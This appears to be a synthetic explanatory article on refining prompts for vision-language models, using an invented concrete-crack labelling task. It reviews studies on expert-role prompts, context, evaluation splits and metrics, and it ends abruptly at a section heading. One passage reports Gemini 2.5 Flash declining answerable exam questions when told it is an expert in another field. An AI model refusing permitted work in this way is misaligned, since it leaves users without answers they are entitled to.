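# Prompt refinement and expert-role prompting for image analysis by vision-language models: what improves, and how far the gains can be trusted

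## What is a prompt for a vision-language model, and what does refining one involve?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, copy tables out of screenshots and, increasingly, do specialist work such as reading scans or inspecting damage. The prompt is the text the user sends with the image. Refining a prompt means rewriting it to improve the answers, without changing the model. Users assign the model a profession, add facts about the case, or specify the format of the answer. These edits usually change some of the answers, but checking whether the new answers are right more often requires labelled images.

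### From image and text to answer

Most current VLMs join a visual encoder to a language model, with a small converter between them. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the steps. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. In Anthropic's Claude models, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, according to the company's user guide *Vision*, so a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel photograph becomes 36 rows of 36 patches, or 1,296 visual tokens. The converter puts these numbers into the form that the language model uses for text tokens, which are the words and word fragments of the prompt.

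The language model then receives one long row of tokens, some from the image and some from the prompt, and writes the answer a token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the row and starts again. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs cheaper to run, gives the usual formula. With V for the visual tokens, Q for the text of the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer:

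p(answer | V, Q) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

Q appears in every factor, so a user who edits the prompt (Q) but keeps the same photograph (V) changes the probability of every word in the answer.

Inside the language model, image and text are combined through attention, a calculation in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens. The weights depend on both the receiving token and the tokens it draws from, so a prompt that mentions rust stains can put weight on brown patches of a photograph that a request for a general description would leave nearly unused. The order of image and text also matters. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common design in which the visual tokens come first and a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The question then affects what the answer takes from the photograph, but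 not how the model represents it. Text placed before the image, such as a system message (standing instructions that precede the user's message), can affect the visual tokens inside the language model, but not the encoder's processing of the pixels. Anthropic advises users to put the image before the text, but adds that other orders still work well.

Google's *Design multimodal prompts*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, illustrates refinement with a photograph of a box of nappies with the number 198 on it. When asked how many days the nappies would last, the model answered 198. Google then revised the prompt, pointing the model to the weight range on the box, which indicates the child's age, and asking it to divide the total by daily use. This time the model answered about 33 days. The guide prints only one answer to each prompt, so the example shows how refinement can work but doesn't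 measure its effect.

A better prompt cannot restore detail lost before the image reaches the encoder. Claude models shrink large images before processing them. A photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels becomes 2,576 by 1,449 for Claude 4.7 and later versions, and 1,456 by 819 for the others. At the smaller size, a crack two pixels wide in the original becomes less than one pixel wide. Cropping the photograph first would help preserve it.

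### The parts of a prompt, built up on photographs of concrete

Suppose an inspector has 50 photographs of concrete surfaces and has labelled every one. Twenty show no crack. Ten show crazing, a fine net of surface cracks, and ten show shrinkage cracks, which open as concrete dries. Six show corrosion cracks, which follow a rusting steel bar, and four show load cracks, which come from more weight than the concrete could carry. (The task and its numbers are invented.) The inspector wants a VLM to assign the same labels, and begins with a bare prompt:

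> What kind of crack is this?

The wording presupposes a crack, though 20 photographs have none. It also leaves the vocabulary open, and an answer such as "a structural crack, probably old" matches nothing on the inspector's list. A fuller version states the task and fixes the answer format:

> Classify the concrete surface in this photograph. Choose exactly one label: no crack, crazing, shrinkage crack, corrosion crack, load crack. End with a line that contains only "Answer:" and the label.

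The opening sentence is the task instruction, which almost every prompt needs. The rest specifies the answer format, mainly so that a short program can extract the label from each reply and compare it with the inspector's. The format can also affect the score, because the program may mark an answer wrong if the model recognises a corrosion crack but gives the word only within a paragraph.

The next version puts a role and some context in front:

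> You are a structural engineer who inspects concrete buildings. The photograph shows {part of the structure}, built in {year}. De-icing salt {reaches / does not reach} this surface.
>
> Classify the concrete surface in this photograph. Choose exactly one label: no crack, crazing, shrinkage crack, corrosion crack, load crack. End with a line containing only "Answer:" and the label.

This is a prompt template, because the inspector fills in the slots marked by braces separately for each photograph. The role prompt, or persona prompt, is the line that assigns the model a profession. It is the same for all 50 photographs and contains no information about any of them. *PromptPrism* (2025), a classification of prompt parts, places role lines among the guidelines that are not specific to a task. Context, by contrast, differs between photographs and can help identify the right answer. For example,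 salt makes corrosion more likely even before anyone has looked at the picture.

The fullest version adds solved examples and a reasoning instruction:

> You are a structural engineer who inspects concrete buildings. Here are two solved examples.
>
> [photograph of a fine net of lines] Answer: crazing
>
> [photograph of a rust-stained line] Answer: corrosion crack
>
> The new photograph shows {part of the structure}, built in {year}. De-icing salt {reaches / does not reach} this surface. First describe the width, direction and pattern of any line in the photograph, and any staining. Then choose exactly one label: no crack, crazing, shrinkage crack, corrosion crack, load crack. End with a line containing only "Answer:" and the label.

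Prompting without solved examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot. Examples show the model what a label refers to in an image and what format the answer should take. Google's guide uses them to set the format. Without examples, the model described a landmark in a sentence. After seeing two landmark images captioned with the city and landmark in a fixed pattern, it described a third in the same pattern.

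A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason in steps before answering. This can matter because, in the formula above, the model's own description of the crack joins the row of tokens, so the probability of the label depends on that description as well as on the photograph. The instruction can be very short. The two templates in *BOS Summary* (2026) differ in little more than the line "Let's think step by step!" and a place for the reasoning before the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a stricter version that sets a limit of 120 words and requires visible evidence. In a control, the researchers keep the reasoning instruction but force the reply to open with the answer line, which separates the effect of the instruction's wording from the effect of the reasoning.

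On the newest models, the instruction may be redundant. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists reasoning effort as a setting that the user sends with the request, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off.

Other writers divide prompts differently. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, also count six common parts, but they include style instructions and leave out the reasoning instruction. They prefer "additional information" to "context", because "context" can also mean everything the model processes at once. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) treats the reasoning instruction as an optional addition to the solved examples. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, sort the instructions in about 57,600 prompts from public software into 42 kinds. The six parts used here (role, context, task instruction, solved examples,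 reasoning instruction, answer format) are the ones people most often edit when they refine a prompt for images.

### The refinement loop

Schulhoff and colleagues describe refining a prompt by hand as a loop of running it on a set of inputs, evaluating the results and modifying the template. The inspector runs the bare prompt on the photographs, compares the answers with the labels and reads the errors. The model may have reported cracks in several sound surfaces, most of which have a straight seam left by the wooden mould. The inspector then adds a "no crack" label to the prompt, along with a sentence saying that mould seams do not count, and runs it again. The inspector keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls. After a dozen rounds, the inspector keeps the version with the best score.

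Most of the skill is in diagnosing errors, because the same wrong label can have different causes. Google recommends asking the model to describe the image, to find out whether it misread the image or went wrong afterwards. If the model describes a shadow as a dark crack, it misread the image, and a sharper photograph or a crop may help more than any change to the prompt's wording. If it describes a rust-stained line along a bar and then answers "shrinkage crack", it went wrong in choosing the label, and defining corrosion cracks in the prompt might fix that.

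The loop has a weakness. An edit that the inspector wrote after looking at a particular photograph will tend to help with that photograph, and the best of a dozen scores on the same images is likely to be too high (an error known as selection bias). Careful work therefore divides the labelled images into separate sets:

- The development set holds the images that the inspector looks at while writing and revising the prompt. Some papers call it the training set, although the model learns nothing from it in the usual sense. Solved examples should come from here.
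- The validation set serves to choose among candidate prompts. The inspector compares scores on it but does not study its errors.
- The held-out test set plays no part in writing or choosing the prompt. The inspector runs the final version on it once, to estimate how the prompt will do on new photographs.

Fifty photographs are too few to split well, which makes it tempting to use all of them for everything. If they are split into 20, 15 and 15, each photograph in the test set counts for almost seven percentage points, and a random 15 will contain only about one of the four load cracks. Basmov and colleagues had the same kind of task with text, which they sorted using a language model. They inspected about 100 items for each major category and revised their prompts until the labels became consistent. Then they judged the quality on another 100 items picked at random.

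### Measuring whether the answers are right

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images the model labels correctly. A prompt that gets 35 of the 50 photographs right has an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy can be misleading when some classes are rare. A model that never answered "load crack" but got everything else right would score 46 out of 50, or 92%, while missing every crack caused by overloading.

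The F1 score deals with one class at a time and combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's "corrosion crack" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real corrosion cracks that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model answers "corrosion crack" for eight photographs and four of them are among the six that really show one, precision is 4/8, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.57. The model that never answers "load crack" has an F1 of zero on that class. Macro F1 is the average of F1 over all five classes, so the four load cracks count as much as the 20 sound surfaces.

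In some tasks, the model gives a ranked list of possible answers, as a doctor might list several diagnoses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is first on the list, and top-3 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first three. Top-3 accuracy is always at least as high as top-1, and it is not very informative when there are few classes. With the five concrete labels, for example, a random ordering would reach 60%.

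### Stability, temperature and the sound of expertise

Even a prompt with good accuracy may give different answers to the same photograph on different runs, partly because the model usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls this randomness by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the model gives "shrinkage crack" 55%, "corrosion crack" 35% and "crazing" 10% at a temperature of 1, the figures become about 70%, 28% and 2% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top label approaches 100%.

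Google describes a temperature of 0 as deterministic, but Anthropic's migration guide warns that 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. It is safer to assume that outputs can vary. A temperature of 0 is also often unavailable on new models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions reject any temperature other than the default, and OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on. The inspector can still measure stability by sending the same photograph and prompt ten times and counting how often the answers agree. This needs no labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can call a corrosion crack a "shrinkage crack" all ten times.

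A new prompt may also make the answers sound more expert, which is the change a reader notices first. Microsoft's *Image prompt engineering techniques*, written for models of the GPT-4 generation, shows a photograph of a car that has hit a pole. Asked what is in the image, the model mentioned a crumpled hood, a partly detached bumper and smoke. Asked to analyse the damage for an insurance report, it added the headlamp and the grille, remarked on the airbags, suggested a low or moderate speed at impact and recommended a detailed inspection. Microsoft presents this as a gain in accuracy and relevance. The second answer is more useful to an insurer if it is correct, but Microsoft reports no check of either answer against the car, and the speed is a guess that the first answer did not make. Similarly, telling the model that it is an engineer could make it say more about load paths and rebar cover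 in the concrete while it still gets only the same 35 photographs right.

### Why people refine prompts instead of retraining

The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on images from the task so that its internal parameters change. Fine-tuning requires labelled data, computing power and access to the model. In *Prompt Mechanisms in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) list as a main advantage of prompting that it changes few or none of the model's parameters, which suits medicine, where labelled images are scarce and expensive. An inspector with 50 photographs also has little data to train on, but can try a new sentence in the prompt within minutes.

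Prompting saves less work than it seems to. Yang and colleagues point out that designing and validating a good prompt also takes varied, carefully labelled images, and that a prompt that works for one scanner or hospital may fail on images from another. A prompt can also become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic tells users who move to Claude Opus 5 to delete self-checking instructions written for earlier models, because the new model already checks its work and these instructions make it check too much.

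## Does telling the model it is an expert make it more accurate?

An expert role is the easiest part of a prompt to add, because the same sentence can be used for every image. Most tests that isolate its effect show little or no gain in accuracy, although nearly all of them used text-only models. A role changes how an answer sounds, and it can change how readily a model reports something serious.

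### Why a role might help

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommend role prompts to their users. *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), cites Google's advice to "assign a role", an Anthropic template that begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and an OpenAI example, "You are a world-class Python developer".

The argument for giving the model an expert role is statistical. A language model learns from text by writers of every kind, and specialist vocabulary appears mostly in text by specialists, whose conclusions are more often right. A role line might therefore make the model more likely to continue as a specialist would. If the inspector's prompt opens with "You are a structural engineer", the model may become more likely to describe a photograph with the words "rust staining along the bar", which make "corrosion crack" a more probable label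 than "shrinkage crack". The role adds no fact about the photograph, so any gain has to come from knowledge that the model already has but would not otherwise use. *Optimizing GPT-4 Turbo Diagnostic Accuracy in Neuroradiology through Prompt Engineering* uses similar reasoning to explain why its prompt told the model to act as an expert in medical imaging. The role was expected to focus the model on one domain and make its diagnoses more precise.

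With images, a role might also influence which parts of the picture the model uses. Shin (2026) tested something similar in *Persona Lenses*. A VLM received a screenshot of a web page and a description of a user, and predicted which elements the user would look at and for how long. When Shin reversed a single interest in the description, for example from passionate about sports to averse to it, the predicted share of viewing time on the sports section changed by 7.6 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 29.6 points in the 32-billion version. These figures measure how much the predictions changed, not whether they were accurate, and a radiologist role could shift a model's attention to the wrong part of an image.

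Some evidence that expert roles improve answers comes from text-only models. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, opened each prompt with "you are a" and one of four identities: AI assistant, medical assistant, neurologist or expert epileptologist (a specialist in epilepsy). Performance rose as the identity became more specialised, by 13.68% for GPT-4 and 4.47% for Mixtral, an open model. The models' confidence rose by similar amounts, 9% and 8%, so it did not reflect the difference in their performance gains.

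Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Principled Personas*, with nine text models and 27 tasks. Expert roles usually either improved performance or made no statistically significant difference. However, adding irrelevant details to the role lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. A longer, more colourful biography is therefore a risk, even when the profession suits the task.

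### Why many clinical studies cannot show the effect

To find out what a role contributes, a researcher can run the same prompt on the same cases twice, with the role line and without it, and change nothing else. This is a role-only ablation. (An ablation removes one component of a system to measure what that component was doing.)

Many clinical studies of VLMs put a role in every prompt, so they can't be used to compare accuracy with and without one. *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents* used two prompts for emergency CT scans of the abdomen. Only one included the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, but both open with "You are an experienced radiologist". *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics* gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same prompt with MRI scans of the brain, and it begins "Imagine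 you are a radiologist". *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of how medical VLMs use their own written reasoning, also gives the model the role of a radiologist in its template for collecting that reasoning.

Using the same role in every prompt is reasonable when a study compares two models, or prompts with and without laboratory results, because it removes one possible source of difference. But the scores don't show whether the same prompt would have done better, worse or the same without the role. The phrase is common in published prompts, which is evidence that using it is customary but not that it improves accuracy.

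Changing several parts of a prompt at once causes a similar problem. The neuroradiology study of GPT-4 Turbo combined the role with step-by-step reasoning and a request for confidence levels. If accuracy rises after all three changes, any one of them could be responsible, or two could help while the third does harm. Likewise, if the concrete inspector added a role and the facts about de-icing salt in a single edit, and the number of correct labels rose from 35 to 40, the facts about salt would explain the gain at least as well as the role.

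### Expert roles on exam questions

Basil and colleagues tested the effect of the role alone on hard, text-only multiple-choice questions. One set, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. The other has 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each with ten options. The researchers tested six models that OpenAI and Google released in 2024 and 2025, and asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt, because a single answer can be a matter of luck.

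The prompts named a world-class expert in one of eight subjects, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks that the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA, no expert role reliably beat the plain prompt in any model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert role, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with five expert roles, including a gain of 8.9 points with the engineer role. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain, so the researchers suspect that the improvement was a quirk of one model.

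The field of expertise named in the prompt made little difference to accuracy. Telling a model it was a physics expert gave no better results on physics questions than the plain prompt did. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in another field, it declined to answer in 10.56 of every 25 attempts on average, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A hospital that reuses its radiologist prompt for photographs of skin might see similar refusals.

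The low-knowledge roles often reduced accuracy. On o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, all three lowered the GPQA score. The models were therefore responding to the role line, which makes the lack of a gain from expert roles more informative. The difference is probably because a model can withhold what it knows when told to be ignorant, but telling it that it is an expert doesn't give it more knowledge. One exception was the young-child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points. A study with dozens of comparisons can expect an occasional result like this by chance.

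Basil and colleagues used GPQA's standard system message, which describes the model as a very intelligent assistant, so their baseline already gave the model a role of sorts. Strictly, their GPQA result shows what a specialist identity adds to that general description.

They also found that a role could greatly change the score on individual questions, in both directions, while barely changing the average. If a user tries the role on three difficult images and two answers become right, that is little evidence that the role improves accuracy overall, because it may have turned right answers into wrong ones on other images.

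Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, ran a comparable test on medical exam questions. Because any extra text can alter a model's answers, they compared seven doctor roles with a plain instruction and, as a control, with an irrelevant sentence such as "This is a sentence." The role prompts differed from both alternatives by less than two points on two of the three question sets, and by almost nothing on the third. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. More senior roles didn't consistently help either. On 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 80.2% as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.3% and 70.7%. Only DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better as the expert, with 89.8% against 89.4%.

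Liang and colleagues then examined three smaller Qwen models, identified the internal units whose activity changed most when a role was present, and switched off the top 5% of them in each of four layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on the licensing questions fell by 5.1 points for the resident, 6.0 for the student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. Switching off the units selected for one role hurt the other roles about as much, which suggests that the models don't have separate units for each role. A role's effect on the model's internal state was concentrated in the early and middle layers and faded towards the final layers, where the model forms its answer. Liang and colleagues conclude that the roles adjust the language of the answer and leave the reasoning largely unchanged.

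### When a role lowers the score

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that expert roles lowered accuracy. They tested six text models with 12 roles, each written at several lengths. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest.

A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to follow requests, adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse dangerous tasks. Hu and colleagues propose that a role line acts on the behaviour learned in instruction tuning, and that the extra attention to instructions interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. This would explain why longer roles lowered MMLU scores more, but they offer it only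 as a possibility, based on the pattern of scores.

In one of their examples, Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3. When given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3 instead of one.

The pattern differed in models trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On a test of open-ended requests, every role raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, and an expert role did no better than a randomly chosen one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger more reasoning. If "You are a radiologist" improves a reasoning model's answers, comparing it with an irrelevant line of the same length would therefore help show whether the profession matters.

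These results conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, who mostly found no significant effect. The two studies used different models and role texts, and Hu and colleagues saw larger losses in models that had been trained more to follow system messages. Neither study found a gain on questions of medical or general knowledge, where an expert's knowledge should matter most.

### A role can move the threshold

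A role can still raise the score on a particular task, as it did with the epilepsy narratives. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen without any improvement in the model's judgement. The study tested five medical language models with and without one added sentence in the system message, "You are a" followed by an identity, and kept the task, cases and settings the same.

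The models read written descriptions of patients and chose whether each should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke and from 201 descriptions of symptoms in routine care. On the emergency cases, telling the models they were emergency physicians or emergency nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points and made their probabilities match their actual success rates more closely. On the routine cases, the same roles often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points.

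Part of the reason seems to be that the medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, whatever the case. In one model, the share of patients sent to emergency care rose by 21 points. This alone could produce gains and losses of that size. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model without a role correctly sends 60 of 100 emergency patients to the emergency department and wrongly sends 20 of 100 routine patients there. With a role that makes it choose emergency care more often for everyone, it might send 80 of the emergency patients and 30 of the routine ones. Accuracy would rise by 20 points on emergencies and fall by 10 on routine cases, although the model would be no better at telling them apart.

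The apparent value of a role then depends on the mix of cases in the test. A radiologist role might similarly make a VLM report more abnormalities, which would raise its accuracy on a test set full of tumours but lower it on screening images, most of which are normal. This is an extrapolation, because Abdullahi and colleagues tested no images. The inspector can easily check it by measuring the role's effect separately on the 30 photographs with a crack and the 20 without one.

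Changing the role's personality did not reliably control the threshold for choosing emergency care. Abdullahi and colleagues made the emergency physician either bold or cautious. In the largest model, HuatuoGPT-72B, the cautious physician chose emergency care in 72% of cases and the bold one in 69%. In MedGemma-27B, the cautious physician chose it less often than the bold one, at 85% versus 87%. The study tested only emergency roles, and a family doctor role might have done better on the routine cases.

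### Roles in tests with images

In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* (2026), orthopaedic oncologists Shi and Tong compared two expert roles on medical images. They used scans from 42 patients with biopsy-confirmed bone tumours or similar lesions. They photographed the scans on a monitor with a smartphone, because doctors in small clinics often send images to specialists this way. They told the model, a version of Qwen3-VL running on a laptop, that it was a consultant in either orthopaedic radiology or orthopaedic oncology, and had it list three diagnoses in order of likelihood. They tested each role with and without retrieval, in which software finds passages in reference works (here a radiology textbook and cancer guidelines) and adds them to the prompt.

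| Role | First diagnosis correct, no retrieval | First diagnosis correct, retrieval | Correct diagnosis in top three, no retrieval | Correct diagnosis in top three, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 12 of 42 (29%) | 6 of 42 (14%) | 15 of 42 (36%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
| Orthopaedic oncologist | 8 of 42 (19%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 14 of 42 (33%) | 14 of 42 (33%) |

With retrieval, top-1 accuracy fell by half under the radiologist role but hardly changed under the oncologist role. Shi and Tong suggest that the oncologist role may have made the model more robust, perhaps because an oncologist's first concern is to rule out malignancy. In one case that fits this idea, a 15-year-old boy with an osteosarcoma, a malignant bone tumour, had injured his leg a day earlier. The model diagnosed a fracture or a growth-plate injury under the radiologist role, but kept a tumour among its candidates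 under the oncologist role.

The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. Retrieval turned seven of the radiologist role's correct first diagnoses into wrong ones and corrected one wrong diagnosis. Shi and Tong report a P value of 0.03 from the McNemar test, which considers only the patients for whom the results with and without retrieval disagree. The exact form of the test is better suited to only eight such patients, and it gives 0.07. The oncologist role also looks steadier partly because it started with fewer correct diagnoses to lose, eight against the radiologist's 12. With retrieval, the two roles ended one patient apart. The study did not test a prompt without a role, so it cannot show whether either role is better than none. Shi and Tong call for larger studies with several models.

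Two other studies measured how much a role changes what a VLM writes about a picture. In Farzulla (2026), *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, the models named three objects in a photograph and gave a use for each, answering as an ordinary adult, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. Farzulla tested whether the role changed the answer more than rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, or running the same prompt again with a different random seed. The experiment covered 48 photographs and two models, and Farzulla scored the difference in meaning between any two answers on a scale where zero means no difference.

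For Qwen3.5-9B, the average distance was 0.315 between roles, 0.300 between wordings and 0.295 between repeated runs. The difference between roles was slightly larger than between runs, but barely distinguishable from the difference between wordings. For an older model, LLaVA 13B, the order was reversed, with 0.284 between roles, 0.311 between wordings and 0.341 between runs. Changing the profession altered its answers less than asking again did. Farzulla did not check whether the objects and uses were correct, so the study measures difference, not accuracy. A fair measure of a role's effect compares the change in the answer with how much the answer varies when the role stays the same.

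An earlier version of this work reported large effects of roles, but Farzulla withdrew several of its claims after rechecking the raw outputs. Of 3,213 readable answers from one model, 363 were empty lists, and 307 of those came from the chef prompt. The analysis had treated every empty list as completely different from the answer it was compared with, so some of the chef prompt's apparent effect came from missing answers.

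*Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (2026), a study of photographs of city scenes, compared about 1,200 role-conditioned answers per image with a handful written without a role. The answers without a role were nearly as similar to the role-conditioned answers as those were to one another. The roles differed mainly in the language the model used to justify its judgements. Similarly, if a model assessing a building as an engineer gave an engineer's reasons but the same verdict, those reasons would not be evidence that the verdict was more accurate.

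### What impairment roles can reveal about expert roles

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether a role affects a VLM's vision. It compared two ways of simulating poor eyesight. In one, the model got a clear photograph and a role that stated how poor the person's eyesight was. In the other, it got no role and a photograph blurred to match. The model had to name the object in the photograph from 16 classes. The benchmark includes answers from people who had looked at the blurred photographs.

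Giving the models the role of a person with blurred vision had no effect on object recognition in any of the 14 models. At the most severe level of blur, people could only guess, while models given the corresponding role still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven of them by as much as in people. The models could estimate fairly well how badly people with such eyesight would do, so they had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't change their own answers.

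Chen also looked inside open models, placing the role before the image so that it could affect how they represented the picture. In four models, the probability of the correct object was 94% to 95% with or without the role, but fell to between 5% and 10% when the photograph was strongly blurred. Chen analysed the internal states of three models and found that the role left the information about the object intact. To check that the method could detect an effect of text, Chen told the models to name a different object, which changed 82% to 99% of the answers.

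Chen tested impairment roles but no expert roles. An impairment role has to take information away from the model, whereas an expert role only has to help it use information already available to it, so a model could fail at the first and still benefit from the second. The photographs also showed everyday objects that the models recognised almost perfectly when the image was clear, which left little room for improvement. The study therefore can't show that a radiologist role is useless on a difficult scan.

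Chen's results weaken one argument for expert roles, that a model "sees" as the person in its role would. Where roles changed answers in Chen's other tests, the models mostly drew on a fact in the prompt or on general knowledge. When asked to read sentences as a particular person with low vision, Gemini stopped within one line of the eyesight score stated in the prompt for 50 of 56 people, even though many of those people could read noticeably smaller or larger print than their score implied. In a test with optical illusions, giving Gemini the role of a young adult raised its susceptibility from 20% to 84% of the human level, but the same role barely changed the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. By analogy, an expert role may prompt a model to recall what radiologists usually say about a certain kind of image, which could help if the model has that knowledge but isn't applying it.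 The role is unlikely to help the model detect a hairline fracture that its encoder has missed.

None of these image studies compares an expert role with no role on images that have known right answers. The inspector could easily test this by running the final prompt on labelled photographs with and without the line about the structural engineer, a few times each.

### Where a role does help

Roles have clearer effects on open-ended answers, where style is part of the quality. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt produced them. The table gives four of the six and the overall average. In the last row, software chose the most suitable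 of the 38 roles for each question.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| General expert in the field | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Best-matched specialist | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

The average scores are almost the same because the roles made the answers deeper and less clear by similar amounts. Answers given with a role contained more technical terms, caveats and structured recommendations, and those from the matched specialists were much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. The accuracy scores are weaker evidence than scores based on an answer key, since one model graded another's answers and such judges tend to favour longer ones.

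The effect of a matched specialist role depended on the type of request. For advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, responses averaged 4.403 out of 5 with the matched role and 4.376 without a role. For explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the prompt without a role scored higher, at 4.435 against 4.319. Matched roles scored higher in medicine and psychology, while prompts without a role did better in the other four fields. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that caution and structure matter more in advice than in explanations.

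Hu and colleagues found a similar division. On open-ended tasks scored out of 10, roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, mostly because the answers followed the requested format and tone more closely. Roles lowered coding scores by 0.65. On one safety benchmark, giving the model the role of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Longer role descriptions worked better than short ones for these purposes, but worse on exam questions.

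People also tend to prefer answers given under an expert role. In a study by Abdullahi and colleagues, three clinicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced each. On questions about patient safety, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the cases where they were at least 50% confident. They had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements about the quality of the reasoning behind triage decisions. The clinicians co-wrote the study and saw only pairs on which three AI judges had agreed unanimously, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary answers. Still, their preference shows why a role can seem to work, particularly to someone who doesn't check the answers against a label.

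For image analysis, this makes a role more useful for writing a report than for choosing a label. A VLM that drafts a letter to a patient, or an assessment for other engineers, may benefit from a role that sets the tone and the expected sections. Basil and colleagues recommend spending the effort on task-specific instructions. Those instructions can also set the style, for example by asking for plain language, a list of findings and a recommended next step. The inspector needs one of five labels for each photograph, so style doesn't help, and the role is worth keeping only if it improves the labels on held-out photographs.

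## Does background information help the model read the image?

Unlike a role line, background information contains facts about the case, and adding it often makes the answers more accurate. But the model can use those facts without reading the image any better. In a 2026 test on chest X-rays, GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases both when it had the X-ray and the accompanying text and when it had the text alone.

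### Directing the model and giving away the answer

If the inspector adds "Look at the lower left corner, beside the drain" to the prompt, the model learns where to look but gets no hint about the label, so it still has to find the crack and classify it. If the inspector adds "A rust-stained line follows the steel bar", the model could answer "corrosion crack" without the photograph. Facts about the building, such as its age or whether de-icing salt reaches the surface, fall in between because they make some labels more likely without settling which is correct.

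Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how such facts can raise accuracy while image reading stays the same. For a choice between two labels:

odds after seeing the photograph = odds from the context × likelihood ratio of the photograph

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the photograph's appearance is under one label than under the other. The inspector's set has six corrosion cracks and ten shrinkage cracks, so without context the odds of corrosion are 6 to 10, or 0.6. Suppose a photograph shows a faint stain that is 1.5 times as probable with corrosion as with shrinkage. The odds become 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so "shrinkage crack" is the better guess. Now suppose the context says the surface is salted, and corrosion cracks outnumber shrinkage cracks two to one on salted surfaces. The odds become 2 × 1.5 = 3, so "corrosion crack" is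 the better guess, although the likelihood ratio is still 1.5. Better image reading would change that ratio, for example if the model noticed that the stain runs along a bar.

A VLM doesn't calculate this way explicitly, but the formula separates the contributions of context and the image, which a single accuracy score mixes together. Doctors also combine a patient's history with a scan, so a gain from context is legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the model reads the image better.

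### Image only, text only and both

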